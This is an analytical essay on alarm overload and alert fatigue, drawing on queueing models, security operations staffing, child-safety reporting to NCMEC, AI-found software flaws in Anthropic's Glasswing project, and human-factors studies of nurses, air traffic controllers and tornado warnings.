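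The curl project has responded by setting a stricter standard for what counts as even a minor vulnerability. Since 26 October it has also asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where others can help assess them. It can't dismiss every minor flaw, because if it refuses to list a genuine vulnerability in the public catalogue, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it.

### Child-safety reports that nobody could act on

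US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, a service run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. NCMEC's Fallon McNulty testified at a trial in New Mexico that the law lets companies choose what to include in these reports, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. A company can therefore meet its duty with a report that is of no use to an investigator.

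The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Staff escalated more than 53,000 of them, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Many of the other reports repeated known material, and only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted were unique.

One automated system produced 1,098,047 of the reports. Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before using them to train AI models, and it removed and reported those flagged as possible abuse material. When people later reviewed these reports, they found that 99.6% were false and only 4,376 were genuine. Yet even if Amazon scanned only two billion items, the scanner wrongly flagged just 0.05% or so of them.

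Even the genuine reports contained no information about a suspect or a location. "There’s nothing then that can be done with those reports," McNulty said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon replied that, because of how it had obtained the data, it did not have the details needed to act on a report.

Other companies had similar problems on a smaller scale. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley published NCMEC's complaints about eight companies that together filed 81% of the year's reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarises them. TikTok routinely reported content that had nothing to do with child exploitation, and told NCMEC it could not commit to a date for fixing this. Police gave feedback on some of Snapchat's reports and found over 80%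 of those unusable. More than 90% of the reports from X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, originally lacked enough information about the user, though the company later resubmitted them with more.

The reports improved once senders had to answer for their quality. Amazon withdrew its 1,093,671 false reports and gave NCMEC the web addresses of the genuine material. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, people at Amazon now check what the scanner finds on the public web before the company reports it. In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting. NCMEC's judgement matters most here because it receives the reports, but its letter doesn't include a new count of how many reports police can use.

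Some of the growth in reports comes from crimes that companies had no duty to report until 2024, when the REPORT Act added child sex trafficking and online enticement. Companies' trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), and NCMEC considers the new figure a more realistic picture of the crime. But NCMEC also found consistency and quality problems in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's enticement and trafficking reports. The wider duty brought in both real cases and unusable reports, and the total count doesn't distinguish between them.

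### Deliberate floods

Some alarm floods are deliberate. Anyone who wants a reviewer to overlook or approve a particular event may benefit from wearing that reviewer down first. For example, many organisations ask staff to confirm each login by tapping a prompt on their phone, and there are well-documented cases of attackers triggering repeated prompts until a tired or annoyed person approved one.

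The standard remedy is number matching, in which the login screen displays a number that the person must enter on their phone to approve the login. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so tapping "approve" out of habit no longer lets an attacker in. The prompts still arrive, however, and an attacker can still get in by persuading the person to enter the number.

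## What happens when alarms exceed review capacity

A queue forms whenever alarms arrive while the reviewer is busy, and its length depends mainly on two rates. The arrival rate is the average number of alarms per hour. The service rate is the average number the reviewer can examine properly in an hour of continuous work. The arrival rate divided by the service rate is the utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time spent on alarms. A reviewer who needs six minutes per alarm has a service rate of 10 an hour, so 8 alarms an hour mean a utilisation of 80%.

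That reviewer has 12 free minutes in an average hour and might seem to be in no danger of falling behind. But some alarms arrive close together and some take longer than six minutes, so delays build up well before utilisation reaches 100%. For one reviewer who takes alarms in order of arrival, the simplest queueing model gives:

mean time in system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

The time in system runs from an alarm's arrival to the end of its review.

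| Alarms per hour | Utilisation | Mean time in system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 11 | 110% | No limit, because the backlog never clears |

Increasing the alarm rate from 8 an hour to 9.5 adds 19% to the work and quadruples the delay. At 11 an hour, the backlog grows by about one alarm an hour for as long as the alarm and review rates stay the same.

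The formula assumes that alarms arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that most reviews are short but a few are very long. It also assumes the queue has had time to settle, which can take days at 95% utilisation, so a shift that starts with an empty queue will have shorter delays. Less variation in review times or arrivals also shortens delays. If every review took exactly six minutes, the delay at 9.5 alarms an hour would fall from 2 hours to about 63 minutes. If the alarms also arrived at exactly even intervals, each review would start immediately and the delay would be six minutes.

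### Why bursts hurt when the average load is low

Suppose the same reviewer works around the clock and receives only 60 alarms a day, an average of 2.5 an hour. Utilisation is 25%, and the formula gives a delay of 8 minutes. But if all 60 arrive at once, the average delay is about 3 hours, and the last alarm waits almost 6. The reviewer is idle for most of the day but cannot use that time to review alarms that have not yet arrived.

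The normal load determines how long the queue takes to recover. While the reviewer works through a burst, ordinary alarms keep arriving, so:

time to clear a burst = alarms in the burst ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

If a team can review 10 alarms an hour, a burst of 60 takes 12 hours to clear when 5 other alarms arrive each hour, 30 hours when 8 do, and 120 hours when 9.5 do. *What "I Love Lucy" teaches us about SOC performance*, an article by the security company Expel, applies this to managers who ask a busy team to "dig deep". Working at higher utilisation may clear more alerts, but it leaves the team less able to handle the next burst.

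Sharing a queue helps with ordinary variation. If two reviewers have separate queues that each receive 8 alarms an hour, and an alarm takes 30 minutes on average from arrival to completed review, combining the queues into one that receives 16 an hour cuts the average to about 17 minutes. The time falls because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has alarms waiting. Sharing doesn't increase the total number of alarms they can review, so it can't help when alarms keep arriving faster than the two can review them together.

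### When a less sensitive monitor catches more

Each day, the monitor in the million-event example flags 9 of 10 harmful events and raises about 10,000 false alarms, more than an ordinary team can review. A team of 20 people, each examining 80 alarms in an eight-hour day, could examine 1,600, or 16% of the total. If they kept the rest for later, after five days they would have about 42,000 unread alarms, more than five weeks' work at five days a week.

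If the reviewers instead pick alarms at random and discard the rest each evening, they catch an average of 16% of the 9 real alarms, or about 1.4 a day. On about one day in five they catch none. A less sensitive monitor, which detects 70% of harmful events and flags 0.1% of harmless ones, would let them catch 7 harmful events a day.

| | Sensitive monitor | Less sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
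| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Alarms per day | 10,009 | 1,007 |
| Share that 20 reviewers can examine | 16% | 100% |
| Harmful events caught per day | 1.4 | 7 |

The team would need about 98 people to catch 7 harmful events with the sensitive monitor. At its current size, it would still catch more harmful events with the less sensitive monitor, even if that monitor detected only 2 of the 10 events, provided the reviewers examined all its alarms.

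This example assumes that every harmful event triggers a single alarm, that a same-day review is soon enough to prevent harm, and that reviewers never misjudge a real alarm. The most important assumption is that reviewers choose alarms at random. Suppose instead that the two monitors are the same software set to different thresholds, and that it scores each alarm. Reviewers could then examine the 1,007 highest-scoring alarms first and 593 of the others with the time left. They would catch about 7.1 harmful events, slightly more than with the less sensitive setting. The other 9,002 alarms contain only 2 real ones, so adding them does little harm if reviewers leave them until last, but a great deal if reviewers choose at random.

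Real reviewers rarely choose alerts at random, but they may not have a reliable score to rank them by either. According to Ndichu and colleagues, overloaded security analysts resort to blanket suppression rules and skim alerts by severity, relying too much on the scores their tools assign. An attacker whose activity gets a low score can then go unnoticed.

The reviewers could also hurry. To read all 10,009 alarms, each would have to examine about 500 a day, slightly more than one a minute. Hurrying would work better than using the less sensitive monitor only if they still recognised more than 7 of the 9 real alarms at that speed.

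### When reviewers tire

The examples so far have assumed that the reviewer's accuracy stays fixed. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring two quantities in a security operations centre: the share of alerts that nobody investigates and the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. They count too high a value of either as alert fatigue, though alerts can also go uninvestigated simply because there are too many. Analysts can investigate more alerts by reading faster or working longer, but this can make their accuracy drop further.

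Turan's simulation of a guard for AI agents shows how a drop in accuracy changes the best referral rate. The 125 test actions include installing a package, deleting files and deploying software. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. The guard allows any action that scores below a chosen threshold and refers all others to a simulated person.

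That person's reliability, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, follows an assumed curve:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

The reviewer's reliability stays at 100% until the number of reviews reaches capacity, then declines, but never below 20%. Turan tried three capacities. With a capacity of 25, reliability drops by two percentage points with each of the next 40 reviews. After those 65 reviews, the reviewer approves 80% of dangerous actions, which include both actions that need approval and actions that should be blocked.

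| Reviews before reliability falls | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when referring everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases the safest policy refers most actions but not all of them.

This result comes from harmless referrals that arrive early, because each one pushes all later reviews one place further along the curve. If extra referrals always came last, fatigue would not produce it, since a tired reviewer with 20% reliability would still catch a few more dangerous actions. In the stretch where reliability is falling, one early harmless referral makes 40 reviews each two percentage points less reliable. If two-thirds of those reviews concern dangerous actions, as in the test set as a whole, about half an additional dangerous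 action gets through on average. If only one in a thousand does, the average is less than a thousandth of an action.

The results don't show how many actions a real guard should refer because, as Turan acknowledges, the rise and fall in safety follows directly from the assumed curve. That curve doesn't allow for recovery after a break. It also starts with a perfect reviewer, so real reviewers might let through more than the table shows. The labels are also open to dispute. Three language-model personas, standing in for reviewers with different attitudes to risk, labelled the same actions. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45.

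In the simulation, the safest number of referrals for a reviewer with a capacity of 25 was 80, so the results do not support a rule that referrals should stay within capacity. The guard was poor at telling safe actions from dangerous ones, and review by a tired reviewer was therefore often better than no review.

Applying the same curve to the million-event example shows how much its assumption of perfect reviewers matters. With a capacity of 25, people who each examine 80 of the sensitive monitor's alarms would recognise about 65% of the real ones they open, and the team's catch would fall from 1.4 to 0.9. With the less sensitive monitor, they would each examine about 50 alarms and recognise 87% of the real ones, so the catch would fall from 7 to 6.1. The less sensitive monitor's advantage would therefore grow from about five times to nearly seven. Physicians who received clinical trial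 alerts for 36 weeks did respond less with exposure, but their decline took months and doesn't support a loss of two points per review.

### The trade-off between speed, quality and cost

An organisation that responds to a growing queue by hiring more reviewers, instead of reducing alarms, has to decide how skilled they should be. Shah, Ganesan and colleagues (2019) modelled this decision for a security operations centre in *Understanding Tradeoffs Between Throughput, Quality, and Cost of Alert Analysis*. Their model searches for the best mix of junior and senior analysts that can analyse all the alerts in time, with good enough judgements, on a limited budget. They tested it by simulating alerts arriving and analysts working through them.

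*An Outsourcing Model for Alert Analysis in a Cybersecurity Operations Center* (Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, 2020) models a centre that hires analysts by the hour to examine clients' alerts. Each job is a group of alerts with a deadline and a maximum error rate, where an error means dismissing a significant alert. Faster analysts tend to be more accurate but cost more per hour. The aim is to meet every deadline and error limit at the lowest cost.

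The best team depends on how many alerts arrive. Suppose a centre can spend $1,000 an hour. Each senior analyst costs $100 an hour, examines 10 alerts in that time and misses 5% of the real ones among them. Each junior costs $50, examines 8 and misses 20%. The budget pays for 10 seniors, who can handle 100 alerts an hour, or 20 juniors, who can handle 160.

With 100 alerts an hour, the seniors catch 95% of the real ones and the juniors 80%. With 160, the seniors have time to review only 100 and catch about 59% of the real ones, while the juniors still catch 80%. Above about 119 alerts an hour, the juniors catch more than the seniors. To keep catching 95% at 160 alerts an hour, the centre would need 16 seniors, which would cost another $600 an hour.

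Finding the best team is hard when there are many jobs and analysts. In the outsourcing model, an exact calculation took between several hours and several days, which is too slow for staffing the next hour. Shah and colleagues first work out how many analysts are needed at each skill level and then choose the individuals. This took less than a second on average and cost at most about 1% more than the exact solution.

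The outsourcing model gives each analyst a fixed error rate and allows for tiredness only by limiting each hire to 12 hours. If accuracy drops earlier in a shift, a schedule that meets the error limit in the model will exceed it in practice. The client can spot a late job from its completion time but may not notice the extra errors, because a real alert that an analyst dismissed looks like any other dismissed alert until someone checks it again.

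### When the alarms are true

Better precision can't prevent overload if there are more real problems than people can handle. This has happened with software flaws found by AI. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its most capable models to find security flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by early November the project's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the maintainers of the affected software. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities, did the count.

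Most of the findings that people have checked are real. According to the project's dashboard, published by Anthropic (2026), the models had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Reviewers still cannot keep up with these findings, just as they cannot keep up with alarms from the million-event monitor, whose precision is about 0.09%. The confirmed findings include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix, so not all of them needed new work. The 94% rate may not hold for the unreviewed findings, because the firms prioritize findings that seem most serious.

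Anthropic's vulnerability-finding project has several successive queues, and the first backlog is in checking the findings. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026), Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 candidates, had manually reviewed about 6,000 and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". By 2 November, it had almost 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more.

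Reporting is another bottleneck. Only 1,862 of the confirmed findings had reached maintainers through the outside firms, and Anthropic says that many confirmed bugs remain unreported for lack of capacity. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked ones. This avoids the wait for the firms' review, but the maintainers then have to check the findings as well as write the fixes.

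The maintainers' backlog has grown too. Openwall (2026), a security website, quoted the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97 of the flaws. By 2 November they had received 5,087 and patched 629. Between those dates, reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches, and the number of unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, so many had received a response but no fix.

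Anthropic's 629 patches and VulnCheck's 217 fixes come from the same project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, while VulnCheck's includes only ledger entries marked "fixed". Anthropic's figure is the better measure of how many flaws have a remedy, but it covers only about one in eight of the reported flaws.

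Not all of the remaining backlog is a sign of overload, because patches take time to write and test. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), nearly two-thirds of the ledger's entries became public after 8 September, so maintainers had had less than two months to address many of them. Over the same period, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If so, delay makes useful alarms useless. However, the ledger is updated in occasional large batches, so some of the sudden rise may reflect late record-keeping.

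Maintainers could still deal with the most dangerous flaws first if the reports ranked them well. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude, Anthropic's model, rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If nine out of ten reports are rated that severe, the ratings barely help maintainers decide what to read first.

Cornelißen also runs a much smaller AI project that has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He credits the checking and evidence that go into each report. His project sent an average of 8 reports per software project, about the same as Anthropic's 7.5, so that average can't explain the difference in results. Better evidence might explain it, as might older reports, simpler flaws or maintainers with more time.

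## How people respond to alarms they have learned to distrust

Reviewers who have time to answer every alarm may still ignore some. After many false alarms, people tend to respond more slowly or not at all, even to real ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but doesn't restore reviewers' trust in the alarms.

### Answering alarms as often as they are true

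*Human Probability Matching Behavior in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) tested how the reliability of alarms affects how often, how fast and how accurately people respond. About 90% of participants answered roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true, a habit known as probability matching. For example, if they expected 60% to be true, they answered about 60%. The other 10% or so answered either all the alarms or none.

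Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike. Suppose 75% are true, and answering a false one is as bad as ignoring a true one. Someone who answers every alarm makes the right choice 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random 75% of them is right less often:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

The few participants who went to extremes may therefore have had the better strategy, provided they chose the right extreme. Which extreme is right depends on precision and on how serious each kind of mistake is, just as it does when setting a monitor's threshold.

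Because of matching, a more sensitive monitor can lead reviewers to catch fewer problems even when there is no queue. In the earlier example of 110 events, the monitor raised 8 real alarms and 12 false ones, a precision of 40%. A reviewer who matches that rate answers a random 40% of the alarms and catches 3.2 of the 10 harmful events on average. With the lower threshold, the monitor raises 9 real alarms and 41 false ones, so precision falls to 18%. The same reviewer then answers only 18% of the alarms and catches 1.6 harmful events on average, despite having time to answer all 50 alarms. Reviewers with other information about an alarm can do better, because they don't have to choose at random.

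### Trusting the alarm and trusting the silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways of depending on a warning system: compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means taking no precautions while it is silent. A nurse complies by going to the bedside when a monitor sounds, and relies on the monitor by working elsewhere while it is quiet.

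In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance (responding when an alarm sounds), and missed events should reduce only reliance (assuming all is well when no alarm sounds). If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast but has never missed a fire, its owner has reason to doubt its alarms but can still assume there is no fire when it is silent.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students who did two tasks at once: keeping a drifting target in place with a joystick and watching a gauge for system failures. Reading the gauge took mental arithmetic because the safe range changed on every trial. For three of the four groups, a computer voice announced failures, with differing reliability. Students in these groups knew whether the voice was perfect and, if not, which kind of mistake it made. Each student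 did 80 scored trials, half of which included a failure.

| Automated aid | True alarms | False alarms | Failures the aid missed | Mean time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 seconds |

Students whose aid gave false alarms were slower than students with no aid, and worse at telling failures from normal readings. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, but took about four times as long as students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they checked the gauge first. Checking made sense because 44% of their alarms were false, but they still accepted about a third of the false ones.

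The false alarms also damaged reliance. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke, but their joystick control was poor even before any alarm or failure occurred. Their average tracking error was 243, against no more than 131 for the groups with a perfect aid or no aid. Missed failures had a narrower effect. Students whose aid missed failures also tracked worse than those with a perfect aid, but they responded just as fast when their aid sounded.

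Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses, and so conclude that the whole system is unreliable. Frequent interruptions might also explain the poor tracking. The students' slower decisions are evidence against a third possible explanation, that they looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, because preparation should have made them faster. Preparing would still have been sensible, since alarms came in 72 of the 80 trials.

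The same asymmetry can appear when neither alarms nor silences are fully reliable. In another experiment, students searched blurred images for a digit, helped by a cue that signalled "target" or "no target". The "no target" cue was right 90% of the time in every condition. Students relied on it when the "target" cue was right 95% of the time, but showed no measurable reliance on it when the "target" cue was right only 75% of the time.

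However, false alarms don't always harm people's other work. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that as a traffic warning system became more prone to false alerts, pilots complied with it less but performed better on their other task. A system that rarely misses anything can let people focus on other tasks, and in that experiment this benefit seems to have outweighed the distraction of false alerts. Dixon and colleagues' groups had only eight students each, and failures were far more common than in most real jobs, so their result is weak evidence of how much harm to expect at work.

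### Long watches and rare targets

Attention can also decline without any false alarms. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime radar operators who missed signals late in their watch. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps for two hours. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Most of this decline in detection, known as the vigilance decrement, appeared within the first hour.

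A reviewer who works through hundreds of alarms to find a real one is watching for a rare signal, which is the task an automatic detector is supposed to spare people. Someone who approves a long run of permission prompts from an AI agent is also watching for a rare signal.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, however long they have been watching. This is called the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned to give up sooner on each image because there was usually nothing to find.

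For a reviewer of alarms, the relevant prevalence is the monitor's precision. If nearly all alarms are false, a reviewer who opens every one may still dismiss real ones after a quick look. At 1% precision, a reviewer who performs like Wolfe's volunteers would mark nearly a third of the real alarms as harmless. The volunteers had little to lose by missing a tool, so trained staff may do better, but the million-event monitor's precision of 0.09% is far lower than any prevalence the volunteers faced.

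### What intensive care nurses hear

Hospitals provide the most detailed measurements of alarms at work. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every monitor alarm recorded in March 2013 in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco, with 77 beds in total. In 31 days, 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day.

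Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. The share varied widely by type, so a nurse who distrusted every kind of alarm equally would be making a mistake. About 32% of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, were false, compared with 67% for a stopped heart and 95% for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which guidelines say needs no treatment in hospital.

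A very small number of patients set off many of the alarms. One patient accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671, because most of the electrodes' readings showed heartbeats too weak for the software to count, and the software didn't make proper use of the one reading that was strong enough. Another patient's steady but abnormal rhythm triggered an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted the limits. The overall figure of 88.8% is therefore a poor guide to the alarms that a typical patient's nurse hears.

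Even accurate alarms often required no action. The monitors correctly reported ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 168 times, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of those episodes lasted the 30 seconds that guidelines require before treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* also found mostly short alarms, with 87% of the 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasting 30 seconds or less.

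Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. As an example of the danger, they describe a death that the American press reported in 2010. The monitor had sounded several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

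### Whether nurses slow down

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) measured responses directly in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, using up to six small cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital. They filmed 210 hours of care given by 36 nurses to 40 patients, during which 5,070 alarms occurred. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward were non-actionable, meaning they were false or required no response.

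The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door, and counted how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: modelled response | Ward: median response | Ward: modelled response |
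|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The researchers fitted a statistical curve to all the responses, and the modelled times from that curve were two to three times as long after 80 or more worthless alarms as after fewer than 30. The median response time shows the same trend more strongly in intensive care, but not on the ward, where nurses answered half the alarms in the noisiest group within 8.3 minutes. The delay on the ward came from the slowest responses. Nurses took 57.6 minutes to answer three-quarters of the alarms in the noisiest group, compared with 17.8 minutes in the quietest. They may have been sorting the alarms and leaving some until later, though the video can't show what they were thinking.

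These results fit the cry-wolf effect but don't establish it. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill patients were. Patients with many alarms may also need more care, which leaves their nurse less time to respond. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* notes that a nurse often has several monitored patients and must choose between alarms that sound at the same time. The groups with the most alarm exposure were small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. The researchers counted alarms from one patient over two hours, so they measured what nurses quickly learn about that patient, which may differ from becoming less responsive to alarms over months.

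A larger study at the same hospital was more reassuring. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, Bonafide and another team filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses for 551 hours and used a model to analyze several influences on response time together. Nurses took about seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but less than one minute when it was actionable. Bonafide concluded that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. They also responded faster when no family member was with the child, presumably because a parent who was there could call for help.

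Some other findings are compatible with fatigue. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues, and all nurses became slightly slower with each hour of a shift. Experienced nurses might have learned to recognise worthless alarms, or they might have stopped paying attention to alarms. The average response time for actionable alarms is probably based on few cases, since only about 1% of the ward alarms in the earlier study were actionable.

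Recent surveys have not settled whether exposure to alarms desensitizes nurses. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* reports a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital in early 2024. Those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. That is surprising if fatigue builds up with exposure, but a survey this small could easily miss a modest difference. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue, although there is no good evidence of how strong the link is.

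### Air traffic controllers

Controllers who guide aircraft between airports receive an automatic conflict alert when two planes seem likely to come too close. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of these alerts at American en-route centres were nuisance alerts, as were 91% of warnings that a plane was too low. Their estimate relied partly on how often controllers responded, so it can't show whether controllers were ignoring alerts that mattered.

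In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used aircraft tracks from around 495 conflict alerts to work out which alerts were true and when the controller had changed a plane's course. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% between centres. If false alerts bred distrust, controllers at the centres with the highest share of them should have missed more true alerts or responded to them later.

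Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true. Often the controllers had already changed a plane's course before the alert sounded. In a conference paper on nearly the same data, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens and colleagues also report that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of planes coming too close to each other. They conclude that the alert software needs no major change to reduce false alarms.

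This is good evidence that false alerts don't always slow people down. But the study compared only five centres, and even at the worst one, the share of false alerts was much lower than the share of non-actionable alarms on a hospital ward. The study therefore can't show how controllers would respond if 99% of their alerts were worthless.

### Tornado warnings

About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes since 1986 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado follows. After adjusting for other differences, it found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

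In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) looked for the same effect in four surveys covering 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether that person said they would take shelter or other protective action. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the true figure. Oddly, those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves.

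Other survey research has found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio does predict how people respond, so the disagreement isn't simply between surveys and casualty figures. Survey respondents may not act in a storm as they say they would. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths but did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with high false-alarm ratios could also have storms that are harder to forecast, or differ in some other way that the model left out. Lim and colleagues' results make the casualty finding harder to explain, because people who don't know how unreliable their local warnings are can't deliberately discount them. They might still be less alarmed by the next warning after several false alarms.

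### Why the effect varies

The share of false alarms can't explain all of these differences. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, 44% of the alarms were false, almost the same as the 45% that Wickens and colleagues found in air traffic control. But the students in the experiment took much longer to respond, while the controllers showed no sign of delay.

One likely reason is that controllers have independent information. Watching the radar screen is their main job, so they have often seen the conflict before an alert sounds. The students could check too, but reading the gauge was slow and took attention from the joystick. In Bonafide and colleagues' first study, nurses outside the room had even less information. Most alarms sent a text to the nurse's phone with only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse usually had to go and look to learn more. Wickens and colleagues also found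 that controllers complied less with alerts about conflicts that were hard to visualise, where their own view of the traffic helped least.

Responding to an alarm also takes more effort in some settings than in others. A controller can check an alert by glancing at a screen already in view. A nurse may have to leave another patient, perhaps dozens of times in a shift, and some nurses heard more than 80 worthless alarms from a single patient in two hours. Taking shelter from a tornado interrupts a household's evening, but a family may hear only a few warnings a year. Because these warnings are rare, people have fewer chances to learn to distrust them, and obeying them takes less effort overall.

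None of these studies varied the independent information people had, or the burden of responding, while holding everything else constant. Controllers also differ from students in their training and in what is at stake. The comparison suggests that false alarms do the most harm when people have no quick way to check them, but an experiment would have to confirm this.

### Numbness or good judgement

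A slow response to a doubtful alarm can be the right decision. The rule for setting a monitor's threshold, which weighs missed events against false alarms, also applies to the person who answers the alarm. If 1% of alarms are real, responding is worthwhile only if ignoring a real alarm is more than 99 times as bad as answering a false one. That is almost certainly true for a nurse with nothing else to do, but it may not be for a nurse who is treating another sick child, because leaving that child could do much more harm.

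Nurses can also improve those odds by considering the type of alarm. On the ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, about 14 of the 1,431 alarms about a patient's condition were actionable, about 11 for oxygen and 3 for breathing rate. None of the 266 heart rate alarms was actionable. In intensive care, oxygen alarms made up a fifth of the total but well over half of the actionable ones. A nurse who hurried to oxygen alarms and took longer over heart rate alarms would respond slowly on average but would quickly reach most of the children who needed help.

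Numbness looks different because it also slows responses to alarms that the person has good reason to believe. The nurses who recalled no alarms before the patient's death in 2010 had no chance to weigh the evidence. It is also a mistake to use probability matching when the alarms are indistinguishable, or to distrust the silence of a monitor that has never missed anything. But the students who checked the gauge before accepting an alarm behaved sensibly, as did nurses who reached actionable alarms within a minute.

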